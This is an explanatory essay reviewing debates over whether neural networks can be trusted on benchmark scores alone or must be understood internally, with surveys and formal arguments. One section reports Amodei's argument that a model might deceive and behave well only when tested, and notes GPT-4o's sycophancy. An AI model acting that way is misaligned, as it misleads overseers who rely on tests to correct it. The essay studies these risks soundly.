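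One of their examples was batch normalisation, a popular technique that rescales activations during training. They admired how well it worked but said nobody understood it. Another example concerned the algorithm that adjusts the weights. Engineers tend to modify a network's design until the usual algorithm can train it. If someone then switches to an algorithm that fits the training data faster, the network may do worse on the test, because its design was adapted to the old algorithm. Engineers who know only the scores will find it hard to improve the design or the algorithm separately.

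A third example from the talk turned out to be wrong. Rahimi had presented a training failure, which followed a change in how a program rounded numbers, as a sign that the algorithm was fragile. A colleague traced the failure to a bug in which the program rounded a setting of 0.999 up to 1 and then divided by zero. The failed run had shown only that something was wrong, and somebody had to follow the arithmetic to find the cause.

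Researchers also often offered explanations without testing them. Jacob Steinhardt later cited his own 2017 paper as an example. He had written in it that data with many dimensions gives an attacker more room, but had run no experiment to test this. In 2018, Hutson reported in *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?* that Rahimi and his collaborators had since collected more cases and proposed remedies.

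LeCun accepted the point about teaching, but doubted that simple theorems about neural networks existed. He noted that physicists have no general formula for the motion of three bodies under gravity. That comparison also supports the other side, because it shows that a system too complicated for a neat solution can still be well understood. Astronomers know the law of gravity and can compute where the planets will be without such a formula.

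Others thought that poor understanding would cause problems later. datapythonista, in *My NIPS write up*, likened poorly understood results to badly written software, which works at first but is hard to build on. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) compares the state of the field to cryptography before modern theory, which its author also calls alchemy when teaching the subject. The comparison is apt where somebody is trying to make a system fail, because a cipher could keep secrets for years and still be broken.

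LeCun's argument is strong as advice to inventors, and Rahimi hardly disputed it. But the steam engine example is little help in deciding whether a hospital should rely on a particular network, which is a separate question.

### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

LeCun addressed trust at the same conference. *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (NIPS, 2017) was about whether machine learning needs interpretability at all. Kilian Weinberger was the fourth speaker. The debate was part of a symposium on interpretability that drew more than 3,000 people.

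A commenter on Andrew Gelman's blog (2018) summarised LeCun's side by comparing neural networks to medicines. People took aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Drug companies test new medicines in stages, beginning with animals, and stop a trial if too many patients die. On this view, testing is what justifies using a medicine, and careful tests justify using a network in the same way.

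The philosopher Alex John London made the argument at length in 2019. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes his examples of aspirin, which doctors prescribed for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and lithium, which has stabilised patients' moods for half a century, though the reasons remain uncertain. The cardiologist Eric Topol adds electroconvulsive therapy, which is highly effective against severe depression.

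Caruana replied in the debate that people can find some faults in the testing only if they can read the model, and he cited the pneumonia model that predicted a lower risk for asthmatic patients. According to the commenter, LeCun conceded only that careful testing is necessary.

That concession matters because a careful drug trial measures how many patients recover, while a typical test of a diagnostic network measures how many images it labels correctly. As Hatherley and colleagues stress, better diagnosis does not automatically lead to better health. Somebody has to act on the label, and may ignore or misread it. So if medicine is the model, networks need trials with patients.

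Some people who want neural networks in hospitals don't want to wait for randomised trials. In the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*, the physician David Naylor lists the belief that everything needs a randomised trial among the forces that could slow adoption. He says most of these systems are diagnostic or predictive tools that cannot reasonably be tested in the same way, though hospitals should still validate them and assess their impact. Naylor may be right, but aspirin would then be a poor precedent for these tools, because it was tested in randomised trials.

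David Bau, then a doctoral student, replied to the medical argument a few days after the conference in *In Code We Trust?* (Bau, 2017). He reported that many of his physician friends regarded a rigorous trial as the ultimate proof. He objected first that no test can cover more than a small fraction of the possible inputs. This is true, but it does little to weaken the medical argument, because the margin of error for a random sample is the same however many cases were possible.

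Bau's other objection, about distribution shift, is much better. The world keeps changing, sometimes because people set out to defeat the system. Doctors used penicillin, one of the drugs on the usual list, for decades before they understood how it worked, and its early successes became a less and less reliable guide to whether it would work as bacteria evolved resistance. Bau accepts that tests would be enough in a small world that never changed.

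Performance tests can also miss rare failures, as drug trials can. Suppose none of the 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a certain side effect. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no cases would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%, so the trial cannot confidently exclude a risk of that size. If millions of people take the drug, that risk could mean thousands of injuries. The symposium's organisers raised this kind of problem in NIPS's *Interpretable Machine Learning*, writing that black-box models would not be enough for safe self-driving cars because engineers need to understand the cars' rare but serious mistakes.

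The later history of aspirin offers some support to both sides. Knowing how it worked let pharmacologists design painkillers meant to spare the stomach, but it took a trial to find that one of them, Vioxx, was dangerous. Vioxx was a commercial success until 2004, when its maker withdrew it because the trial had found more heart attacks and strokes among the people taking it.

How much testing can achieve on its own also depends on whether the tests are expensive or harmful. The statistician who posted on Andrew Gelman's blog saw no need for interpretability in Go, where a program can generate unlimited games for free. In fields where each new observation costs money or harms somebody, he thought people needed to understand a model to check whether its predictions made sense.

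### People cannot explain themselves either

In a speech in Sydney in June 2017, Peter Norvig, then head of research at Google, defended the black box on different grounds. According to Axios' *The battle behind making machines more human-like*, he argued that we should not expect intelligent computers to explain their conclusions, since people are poor at giving the true reasons for theirs. The argument also requires the premise that we rely on people anyway. If a doctor with a good record does not have to give a true account of her thinking, it seems unfair to demand one from a machine.

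In the University of Toronto interview, Geoffrey Hinton illustrates the first premise by writing a "2" and asking what makes it a two. Whatever features people name, he says, he can show them another two with none of them. Radiologists are in the same position when they read a scan. The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues (2019), quoted by Hatherley and colleagues, observe that people are often wrong about their own motives and are skilled at inventing reasons afterwards, which hides the problem.

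David Ferrucci, who led the IBM team behind the quiz-playing program Watson, told Axios that he still needed an explanation so that he could criticise it. Such criticism is possible even if nobody has perfect self-knowledge. Hatherley and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which describes how someone reached a judgement, from a justification, which gives reasons to think the judgement is good. A radiologist who doesn't know how her visual system works can point to a shadow on the scan and say why it is worrying, and a colleague can look at the same shadow and disagree.

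The comparison with people is also incomplete, because researchers can examine a network far more freely than anyone can examine a radiologist's brain. Norvig's point is a good reason to distrust a chatbot's account of its own reasoning, but it is not an argument against studying the network's mechanism directly.

There can also be good reasons for a double standard. Different doctors make different mistakes, so a second opinion catches some of them, but a thousand hospitals that use the same network will all make the same mistake. In *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average*, the philosopher of medicine Blunt sees an advantage in this uniformity. Because an AI surgeon is in effect one surgeon everywhere, researchers could learn its weaknesses from outcomes much faster than those of many separate human teams.

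Norvig's argument succeeds against a blanket ban on unexplained systems. Even Hatherley and colleagues, who want interpretable systems, call the comparison with other opaque things in medicine a powerful criticism of anyone who rejects all black boxes.

### The cost of refusing an accurate black box

Hinton has personal reasons for impatience. His first wife died of ovarian cancer, and his second wife had cancer when he wrote an article for the medical journal JAMA in 2018. The article cited a Stanford study in which a network identified cancerous skin lesions as accurately as dermatologists. In February 2020 he asked his Twitter followers to imagine that they had cancer and could choose between a human surgeon who cures 80% of patients and a black-box AI surgeon that cures 90%. He asked whether they wanted the AI surgeon to be illegal.

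London had already supplied the general form of the argument:

1. The most accurate medical systems are often the ones that nobody can explain.
2. A less accurate system makes more mistakes, and patients suffer for them.
3. Without good evidence of some benefit that makes up for this, a general preference for simpler models is a "lethal prejudice".

The AI researcher Kate Crawford replied to Hinton by asking about the other 10%. Perhaps the AI surgeon had learned mostly from white men and did worse for women and Black patients. Blunt took this argument further. To illustrate it, suppose 1,000 patients belong to two groups, as follows.

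| Patients | AI surgeon cures | Human surgeons cure |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (800) | 760 (95%) | 640 (80%) |
| Group 2 (200) | 140 (70%) | 160 (80%) |
| All (1,000) | 900 (90%) | 800 (80%) |

Hinton's figures are correct for the whole population, but a patient in the second group should choose the human surgeon. Sending each group to the surgeon who does better with it would cure 920 people, more than either surgeon could alone. If success depended on the shape and size of the tumour, a hospital could match patients to surgeons in the same way.

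But we found the problem by counting cures in each group, without looking inside the AI surgeon. Crawford's reply is a very good objection to relying on a single average score, and the remedy is more detailed testing. Understanding the AI surgeon would help most when nobody knew which groups to compare. Blunt accepts that hospitals will often have only the outcomes, and that the patient should choose the AI if nobody can break them down further.

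Hinton's question also assumes we know that the AI has a 90% chance of curing the next patient, which is what testing has to establish. And Hinton asks only whether the AI surgeon should be illegal. Someone could answer no, choose the AI, and still want researchers to find out how it works.

Hatherley and colleagues answer London more directly, arguing that accuracy helps patients only if doctors use the system well, which they may not. Experts often reject an algorithm's advice after seeing it make even a minor mistake, and more often when the algorithm seems opaque. Some pathologists in one study did not need high accuracy, because they wanted software only to point out suspicious regions, which they would then judge themselves.

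A made-up case shows how a less accurate system could do more good. Doctors working alone diagnose 80% of cases correctly. A black box is right in 90% of cases, but doctors follow it only half the time, so 85% of patients get the right diagnosis. An interpretable system is right in 88% of cases and doctors follow it nine times in ten, so 87.2% of patients do. These figures assume that doctors are no better than chance at knowing when to follow either system. If doctors learned to follow the black box as often as the interpretable system, it would do better, with 89% of patients correctly diagnosed.

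Hatherley and colleagues claim only that an interpretable system may do better in some cases. They think designers have reason to respect doctors' preference for such systems, even if it is a prejudice. That is sensible commercial advice, but it would be odd to leave the prejudice unchallenged if it were causing patients to die. Lipton (2017), in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, objected that the complaint in his title was not a sufficient basis for a field of research. Patients may agree with London. Hatherley and colleagues mention a study of citizens' juries whose members were less inclined to put interpretability above accuracy in health care than in other areas.

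### Using simple models instead

The arguments London and Hinton make about lost lives all depend on the premise that making a model interpretable reduces its accuracy. Many advocates of interpretability have accepted this premise. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, said that the most accurate methods are often the least intelligible and concluded that using them in health care can be dangerous despite their accuracy.

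In a 2019 article that Hatherley and colleagues discuss, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. When the data consist of meaningful quantities, such as age, blood pressure and previous illnesses, she finds that simple models usually perform about as well as deep networks. They can even perform better, because an analyst who can read a model will notice when it has learned something silly, correct the data and train it again. The gain from doing so can be larger than the small difference between algorithms.

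Rudin is critical of post-hoc explanations because they only approximate what the model computes, so a doctor who receives one has reason to doubt both the explanation and the model. She agrees with the sceptics on this point but draws the opposite practical conclusion. For high-stakes decisions, she would allow a black box only after someone had shown that no interpretable model could match its performance.

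Rudin's argument puts the burden of proof on London, and it is a serious answer to him for tables of medical or financial data. If an interpretable AI surgeon could also cure 90% of patients, Hinton's dilemma would disappear. Rudin also cites image-recognition networks that researchers have made interpretable without losing much accuracy. But nobody has produced a simple model that can translate a novel or write a computer program. For systems that do such things, the options are to avoid using them, to trust tests, or to study the trained network.

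### Networks as objects of natural science

Chris Olah chose to study neural networks. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, a 2021 interview, he points out that they do things no programmer knows how to write a program to do. He says that if an alien organism landed on Earth and could do the same, biologists would fight for the chance to examine it. He thinks we urgently need to know how these systems do what they do.

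Good benchmark results don't weaken this argument. A perfect score would make a network more interesting to study, and the fact that an engineer never needed to know how it worked wouldn't show whether that knowledge was worth having. Olah imagines people using an AI as a microscope, to learn what it has learned about the world instead of just taking its advice. He finds something sad in a future where AI is safe and people live happily in a world they no longer understand.

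Olah responds to the claim that neural networks are inscrutable by arguing that they have something like a shared anatomy. He reports that the same features, and even the same circuits connecting them, form in image-recognition networks with different designs and training data. A few resemble findings in neuroscience. If this holds generally, researchers can apply what they learn about one network to others, as anatomists do with animals.

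Olah's own standard for success is to understand a piece of a network so well that a person could write its weights by hand. The field was far from meeting it. Olah said the largest circuit that researchers had carefully understood had about 50,000 weights, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions, millions of times as many. He called the worry about scale very reasonable, but hoped that recurring patterns would reduce the work and that people would pay for a great deal of labour if the stakes were high enough.

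Olah also described what would still be useful if he was too optimistic. Researchers who could not understand a whole model might understand the part that deals with other people, and so be able to tell whether the model was being manipulative. Failing that, they might catch some problems some of the time, and get the chance to start again instead of putting a flawed model into use.

### When the behaviour may be deceptive

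Dario Amodei, who founded the AI company Anthropic with Olah and others, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that behavioural tests cannot detect some dangers. He reasons that nobody writes a model's goals into it during training, so it could develop a tendency to deceive people without anyone intending this. A deceptive model might behave well whenever it was being tested, so its good behaviour would be poor evidence of honesty. Amodei compares relying on such evidence to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. He concludes that somebody has to look inside a model to settle whether it is deceptive.

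This is a stronger objection to the claim that benchmarks are enough than any based on aspirin, because a drug does not behave differently in a clinical trial. It also differs from the complaint that tests are too small or out of date, since more tests of the same kind would not help if the model could recognise them.

Amodei makes a similar point about misuse. Companies try to stop their models from giving out dangerous information, such as how to make biological weapons, but they can discover tricks that get round the safeguards only by chance or by searching for them. He hopes that companies could block such tricks systematically by looking inside the models. He adds that opacity prevents AI from being used for some purposes, including mortgage decisions that the law requires lenders to explain.

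The objection shows that behaviour is not enough, but it leaves open whether inspection can fill the gap. Amodei wants a scan, like an MRI, that would reveal lying, power-seeking and other faults in a model with high probability. He strongly expected interpretability to reach this point within five to ten years, and gave Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. He reported that researchers had found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but that even a small model may have a billion concepts or more. He also feared that very powerful AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027, before the scan was ready.

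Amodei conceded that, when he wrote, nobody had solid evidence of deception and power-seeking in real-world conditions. He attributed this partly to the opacity of models, which kept researchers from detecting any deceptive reasoning inside them. He may be right, but this is an awkward position for an advocate, because the lack of evidence is then compatible with both the presence and the absence of danger. He also says openly that Anthropic planned to sell interpretability as a commercial advantage.

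### An advocate who would still rely on testing

Christopher Potts wrote his replies to the sceptics in August 2025 for a meeting on the next five years of interpretability. He tells those who consider analysis overrated that the same reasoning would have epidemiologists do without genetics and structural engineers do without models of wind. He can see why a company might wait and spend its money on better models for now, but he thinks it should hope that someone else is investing in analysis.

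Other sceptics say that interpretability has not improved any models. Potts lists cases in which it has. In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used a new method of analysing a network's decisions to find a classifier that set a record on ImageNet. The discovery of induction heads, parts of a language model that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text, led to better designs for a rival type of model. Potts then makes a much broader claim, counting as interpretability all the informal study of networks behind the field's major innovations. A sceptic could accept that definition without changing how they work, since engineers who rely on benchmarks also investigate why a score is low.

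Some people cite Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" and expect any method based on human insight to lose to scale eventually. Potts answers with an example from the transformer, which needs a way to represent word order. Early versions assigned a code to each absolute position in the text. Researchers studied what the models did with these codes, saw their limits, and found schemes that made today's very long inputs possible. Nobody had to build knowledge of grammar into the model, and scaling up the original codes would not have worked.

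Potts admits that he has no such answer on safety. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, traced the causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody analysed the model's circuits or activations to do this. Potts thinks most gains in safety have come this way, and he advises his own field to diversify away from AI safety and achieve more concrete successes in improving models.

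This is why Potts would still rely mainly on adversarial testing in the near term. He would also invest seriously in interpretability over the long term, first to strengthen those tests with analyses of the model's activations, and later to have something to use when the tests begin to fail. He considers that failure inevitable as models take on higher-stakes work and face more determined adversaries.

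## Surveys and publication studies: how common the view is

People who work on interpretability, including Potts, are used to being dismissed, but their experience doesn't show how many researchers think that benchmarks are enough or that networks are beyond understanding. Measuring that requires counting what researchers publish or asking them what they believe, and the two methods give rather different answers.

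### What influential papers emphasise

Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, studied the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence and recorded every quality presented as desirable in machine-learning research. Performance, a category that included accuracy and record scores, appeared as a value in 96 papers, followed by generalisation (89), building on past work (88), quantitative evidence (85), efficiency (84) and novelty (77).

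A paper could express several values at once. Those six figures add up to 519, so the average paper expressed more than five of the six, and praise for performance did not rule out an interest in understanding. "Understanding (for researchers)" was on the list of values, and at least a dozen of the 100 example sentences that Birhane and colleagues picked at random carry that label. Two of them are about why batch normalisation works, which Rahimi and Recht had said nobody understood. So the 96% figure shows that researchers almost always had to talk about performance in influential papers, not that they thought performance was enough.

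The omissions the study found are more revealing. In the 100 papers, researchers consistently measured performance as the average number of correct answers, weighting every case equally, and did not discuss that choice. Only two papers mentioned that the work could do harm. Researchers who thought a good score was enough to decide whether to trust a system would write papers like these, but so would researchers who thought that decision was someone else's responsibility.

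Pairs of annotators agreed only moderately, after correction for chance, on which values appeared in a given paper, but they agreed well on which were most common overall. A more serious problem is that the sample contains no rarely cited papers for comparison, so we can't tell whether stressing performance helped these papers get cited. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) applies a similar approach to abstracts from many fields, but leaves the link with citations for future work.

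Citations can also show whether anyone uses research that aims at understanding. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) studied citations in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. They collected every paper from its two main conferences, ACL and EMNLP, between 2018 and 2023, along with the papers these cited and the papers that cited them, for a total of 185,384. They defined "interpretability and analysis" as any work that seeks a deeper understanding of how models behave or what happens inside them, so a purely behavioural study could qualify.

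Most citations to interpretability papers came from outside the subfield. A randomly chosen interpretability paper from the 2023 conferences has a 57.1% chance of being cited more than a randomly chosen machine-translation paper from the same conferences. But 28 of the 50 most cited papers from other subfields did not draw heavily on any interpretability work, according to automatic labels from the search engine Semantic Scholar. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that interpretability findings probably did not drive the most influential research.

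Still, the other 22 papers drew heavily on interpretability work, which seems like a lot if the subject has no practical use. Mosbach and colleagues also examined 456 papers from other subfields that relied heavily on one of the ten most cited interpretability papers, and about a third were automatically labelled as proposing new methods. These labels don't show whether the inventors would have had the same ideas without the interpretability work.

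### What researchers say about benchmarks

Researchers are much more critical of benchmarks when asked for their opinion. In May and June 2022, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) asked people in NLP whether they agreed with about 30 contested statements, and how many others in the field they thought would agree. The results cover 327 people who had published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of everyone who met that condition. The table excludes those who did not take a side.

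| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| The field focuses too much on optimising performance on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |
| The field focuses too much on scaling up models | 72% | 58% |
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| Text-only benchmarks can, in principle, measure how well a model understands language | 36% | 47% |
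| Most recent research on building explainable models is on the wrong track | 50% | 36% |

The 88% would be very surprising if most of the community accepted the sufficiency claim. It would still be possible, because someone could consider benchmarks a perfectly good way to judge models and be tired of papers that raise a score by half a point. The statement about scaling is so strong that people could reject it and still expect scale to solve most problems.

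The sample had biases. Americans were overrepresented, 73% of respondents were academics, and many had heard about the survey on Twitter. The 31% who worked on interpretability and analysis might be expected to dislike benchmarks. But even if they all agreed that benchmarks got too much attention, roughly 83% of the other respondents must have agreed too.

Respondents' guesses about their colleagues' views may partly explain why faith in benchmarks can look more common than it is. On average, they underestimated opposition to benchmarks by 23 percentage points and overestimated faith in scaling by 30. Michael and colleagues point out that a young researcher may avoid an important topic because they think reviewers won't value it. If enough people do this, they will keep producing papers that few of them think the field needs, and the incentives Koch and Peterson describe also encourage such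 papers. This can't be the whole explanation, since respondents still guessed that 65% of their colleagues were critical of benchmarks.

Mosbach and colleagues also ran a survey, between March and June 2024. It received 138 replies, 61% of them from people who did not work on interpretability. All but five respondents considered such work important. Most thought that NLP's progress over the previous five years would have been slower without it, but still possible. That view fits the historical record fairly well. Respondents who worked on interpretability gave it less credit for that progress than the other respondents did.

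Answers varied with the purpose. For work on bias, 72% of respondents called interpretability and analysis very important, while 31% said they were not important for engineering large language models. We would expect roughly this pattern if people found benchmark scores more adequate for improving a model than for deciding whether to trust it.

In the written comments, respondents who didn't find interpretability useful in their own work often said that scale and performance are all a good model needs, and that interpretability matters only for understanding models, not for building them. This group was small, but people with no interest in the subject were also less likely to fill in the survey. PhD students made up 41.3% of the sample, which included only five full professors and one industry practitioner who was not a researcher.

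One respondent complained that the questions were about whether interpretability was useful, not whether it was the best use of limited time and money. This is a good objection, because a moderate sceptic, who would only put the money elsewhere for now, could have honestly ticked "important".

### Doubts about whether understanding is possible

The nearest thing to a poll on the inscrutability claim is a survey question about explanations. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023, 15% of those they contacted. All had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. They asked 912 of them whether users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choice, meaning that the AI correctly explains its internal decision-making in a way people can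 understand. Only 20% thought this more likely than not, and the median answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance of 10% to 40%.

Most of these researchers expected opacity to last at least five years. But the question was about what ordinary users can learn from a system's output, and a specialist with access to the weights may be able to learn much more. Someone who works on circuits could have answered "very unlikely" without doubting that circuits can be understood.

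Grace and colleagues also asked about 2043, and the median respondent saw an even chance that at least some leading systems could by then be trusted to explain their actions accurately. People who thought such explanations impossible in principle would not give that answer. The figure is higher partly because the date is later and partly because the question was about some systems rather than typical ones, which is an easier standard to meet.

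These forecasts deserve only moderate weight, because the researchers' answers could vary widely with the wording of the question. When they predicted when machines would outperform people at every task, they gave a 50% chance of it happening within 17 years under one wording and within 34 years under another. Their pessimism about explanations also didn't mean they dismissed the research. In the same survey, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, and the question's first example of such research was making algorithms easier for people to interpret, though they may have been thinking of the other examples.

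The NLP researchers surveyed in 2022 were more openly doubtful. Half of those who took a side thought that most recent research on explainable models was on the wrong track, and between 37% and 50% thought the same about research on interpreting black-box models. Some respondents asked whether "wrong track" meant asking the wrong questions or finding the wrong answers. The statement would draw agreement both from people who had given up on understanding networks and from people who had a better method in mind.

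### Counting a field whose name has changed its meaning

Growth in publications might be a sign that scepticism is fading. Mosbach and colleagues counted 90 interpretability and analysis papers at ACL and EMNLP in 2020 and 160 in 2023, the fastest growth among the tracks they compared. In *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), Calderon and Reichart retrieved more than 14,000 papers from the previous decade and used a language model to pick out about 2,000 on interpreting NLP systems. They report that the annual number of these papers doubled after large language models arrived.

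Outside NLP, nearly half of the papers used explanations in ordinary language, which can include a model's own account of its reasoning, and few papers tried to explain a network's internal components.

Mechanistic interpretability is even harder to count. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found people using the term in four ways:

- **Narrow technical:** research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network.
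- **Broad technical:** any research that describes a network's internals.
- **Narrow cultural:** research by members of one particular community.
- **Broad cultural:** all research on interpreting AI, especially language models.

The mechanistic interpretability community grew up separately from an older one in NLP. Chris Olah coined the term in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from work on saliency maps, which were then mostly what interpretability meant in computer vision. In 2021 he and his colleagues turned to language models, which NLP researchers had been examining with probes and studies of single neurons since about 2016. Those researchers had once struggled to find an audience, but their first BlackboxNLP workshop, in 2018, immediately became one of the most popular workshops at any ACL conference.

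Many of the newcomers came from outside machine learning, drawn by the argument that language models might threaten humanity's survival and that understanding them could reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI. When they began to publish at conferences, NLP researchers complained that they were reinventing existing tools. But the new community had energy, students and millions of dollars in grants from charities, and many of the older group began to call their own work mechanistic.

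This history distorts any count. A search of conference proceedings will miss most of the community's early work, so the field will seem to have started smaller and grown faster than it did. Searching for the name also makes a change in wording look like growth. If researchers publish 100 papers a year on the insides of networks, and 10 of them use the word "mechanistic" one year and 60 the next, the search will show a sixfold increase even though the amount of research hasn't changed.

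Sorting papers by method isn't easy either. In activation patching, a researcher replaces some of a network's activations with those from another input and sees how the output changes. Neel Nanda, a leading member of the community, classified this technique as mechanistic, but he did not classify the paper he credited with it as mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe also report that safety researchers question the value of mechanistic work, so belonging to the community doesn't reliably show that someone believes in its programme.

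### The 2010s and 2026

It is fair to call reliance on benchmark scores the "prevailing" practice among researchers in the 2010s. Nearly all the influential papers from 2018 and 2019 highlighted their performance, and hardly any discussed what might go wrong. All three opinion surveys date from the 2020s, so it is unknown whether most researchers in the 2010s also believed that scores were enough. The large attendance at BlackboxNLP in 2018 suggests that many people in NLP already wanted to know what was happening inside their models. None of these studies shows that most researchers of that decade thought networks were impossible to understand.

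The evidence suggests that the sufficiency claim is not the prevailing opinion in 2026, but that evidence is getting old. The most recent survey closed in June 2024, and models have changed a great deal since then. Two of the three surveys covered only NLP, and none reached many of the engineers who build commercial systems, who may be most inclined to trust scores. The 2025 review of open problems in interpretability by Sharkey and colleagues had authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Harvard and MIT, so the subject had serious institutional support by then, though we can't infer what their colleagues thought from the author list.

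Practice may have changed less than opinion. Up to 2023, the most cited work in NLP generally made little use of interpretability, and developers may well still build models mainly by watching benchmark scores. Doubt about understanding neural networks was also common when researchers last gave their views, but it was mostly about current methods and the next few years.

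## Formal arguments about the limits of inspection and of testing

The researchers who doubted that anyone would soon understand neural networks were mostly judging the methods of their day. A mathematical argument could settle more, because it may also apply to methods nobody has invented yet. There are formal arguments against inspecting networks and others against relying on tests. They all depend on assumptions about what an explanation has to achieve or how people will use the network, and disputes are usually about those assumptions.

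### How much a short explanation can hold

In their AI Frontiers essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that a kilobyte of text could explain a model whose weights fill terabytes. A kilobyte is 8,000 bits, so there are 2^8,000 different texts of that length. A terabyte is 8×10^12 bits, so weights of that size have 2^(8×10^12) possible settings. If we gave every setting a one-kilobyte description, an average of 2^7,999,999,992,000 settings would have to share each text, so we cannot describe every network of this size completely in a kilobyte.

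Some of those settings behave identically, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the network's output. But ignoring the order of the neurons in a layer of 10,000 saves only about 118,000 bits, or 15 kilobytes.

The calculation doesn't apply to descriptions that leave things out. For example, the exclusive-or network A adds its two inputs before doing anything else, so its output depends only on their sum. This is also true of infinitely many other networks, so it doesn't identify A, but it is enough to predict that A gives the same output at (0.5, 0.5) as at (1, 0). A useful partial explanation can be as short as one binary digit, such as a yes or no to whether a model uses the patient's postcode, because it doesn't have to single out one network.

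Lillicrap and Kording would reply that the details a summary omits matter in a hard task. In Go, unlike noughts and crosses, any small set of rules leaves out a lot of information about how to play better. They put the number of reasonably probable games at about 10^1,600, so a fact that rules out half of them lowers the exponent by only 0.3. This is a convincing reason not to expect anyone to play Go well from a summary, but a weaker reason to think that nobody could learn from the weights which kind of position a Go program misjudges.

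A complete description can also be short and still explain nothing. As the blogger kripken notes, the chess program AlphaZero learned from the rules alone, by playing against itself. Anyone with the rules, the training program and the random numbers it used could in principle reproduce the weights exactly, so together they are a complete description, and a much smaller one than the network. Reading it wouldn't tell anyone why AlphaZero prefers one move to another. Lillicrap and Kording expect most of the information in a working model to come from a complicated world. Very little of AlphaZero's did, but the network is still hard to understand because it takes so much work to get from the short description to what the network does.

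*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) draws a related distinction between compression that improves understanding and compression that only abbreviates. Kepler compressed two decades of observations of the planets into three laws, which helped people understand the planets better, whereas a stenographer's shorthand only shortens the record. So compactness is not enough for understanding. The AlphaZero example also suggests that the amount of information in a network is a poor measure of how hard the network is to understand.

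### Predicting a system without running it

Hendrycks and Hiscott also have an argument that doesn't depend on file sizes. They regard a large network as a complex system, whose behaviour emerges from huge numbers of parts interacting through weak, nonlinear connections. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. A driver who chooses one of two adjacent parking spaces often can't say why. Hendrycks and Hiscott think it is only an assumption that a network's reasoning consists of steps a person could grasp.

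Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer a top-down method called representation engineering. Researchers look for a pattern of activity across many neurons that corresponds to a characteristic such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken it. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that this has made models more honest and more robust to attack, and has removed knowledge that people could misuse. They also point out that models often behave much as before when researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that the organisation of the parts matters more than any one part.

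The contrast with mechanistic interpretability is smaller than they suggest, because the features that sparse autoencoders find are also patterns across many neurons. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues reject the charge that the field is reductionist. Biologists study mechanisms in ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules without having to treat the smallest parts as the most real. Even weather forecasting fits this view, since forecasters' computers apply the laws of physics to large blocks of air.

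Lillicrap and Kording raise a difficulty for any high-level description, including the ones Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer. Physicists can summarise a gas by its temperature and pressure because all its atoms are alike and the effects of their past soon disappear. In a brain, each cell may be unique and may carry effects that go back to the animal's birth. The neurons in a trained network are more like brain cells than gas atoms, so an average over many of them could miss something important. Lillicrap and Kording still accept that an incomplete description could have practical uses, such as predicting eye movements.

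A more extreme claim is that, for some systems, the quickest way to find out what they will do is to run them. Alan Turing proved a result of this kind in 1936, showing that no single method can determine, for every computer program, whether it will ever stop. kripken points out that a network run in a loop, so that it can read its own earlier output, can carry out any computation if it has enough time and memory. So no method of inspection can determine, for every such system, whether it will ever produce a particular word.

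Inspection can still be useful despite Turing's theorem. The theorem rules out a single method that can tell, for every program, whether it stops, but programmers can still prove that a particular program stops. A single pass through a neural network always stops and usually takes little compute. People inspect networks to learn about many inputs at once, or about situations they don't want to try.

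The theorem also limits testing. A tester who watches a program for a year without seeing the word can't be sure it won't appear the next day. If the only way to predict an AI agent is to run it in the exact environment where people will use it, laboratory tests aren't reliable either.

### The cost of finding a circuit

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied the narrower question of how much work a computer must do to find a circuit in a multilayer perceptron. Multilayer perceptrons are networks of plain layers, like the exclusive-or examples, and today's language models also contain them. In a typical version of the problem, the computer receives a network, an input and a size limit, and must find a set of neurons within that limit that gives the same output as the full network on that input when all the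 other neurons are switched off.

Trying every set of neurons is infeasible. A network with 100 neurons has 2^100 sets, about 1.3×10^30. A computer checking a billion sets a second would need about 40 trillion years, and each additional neuron would double the time.

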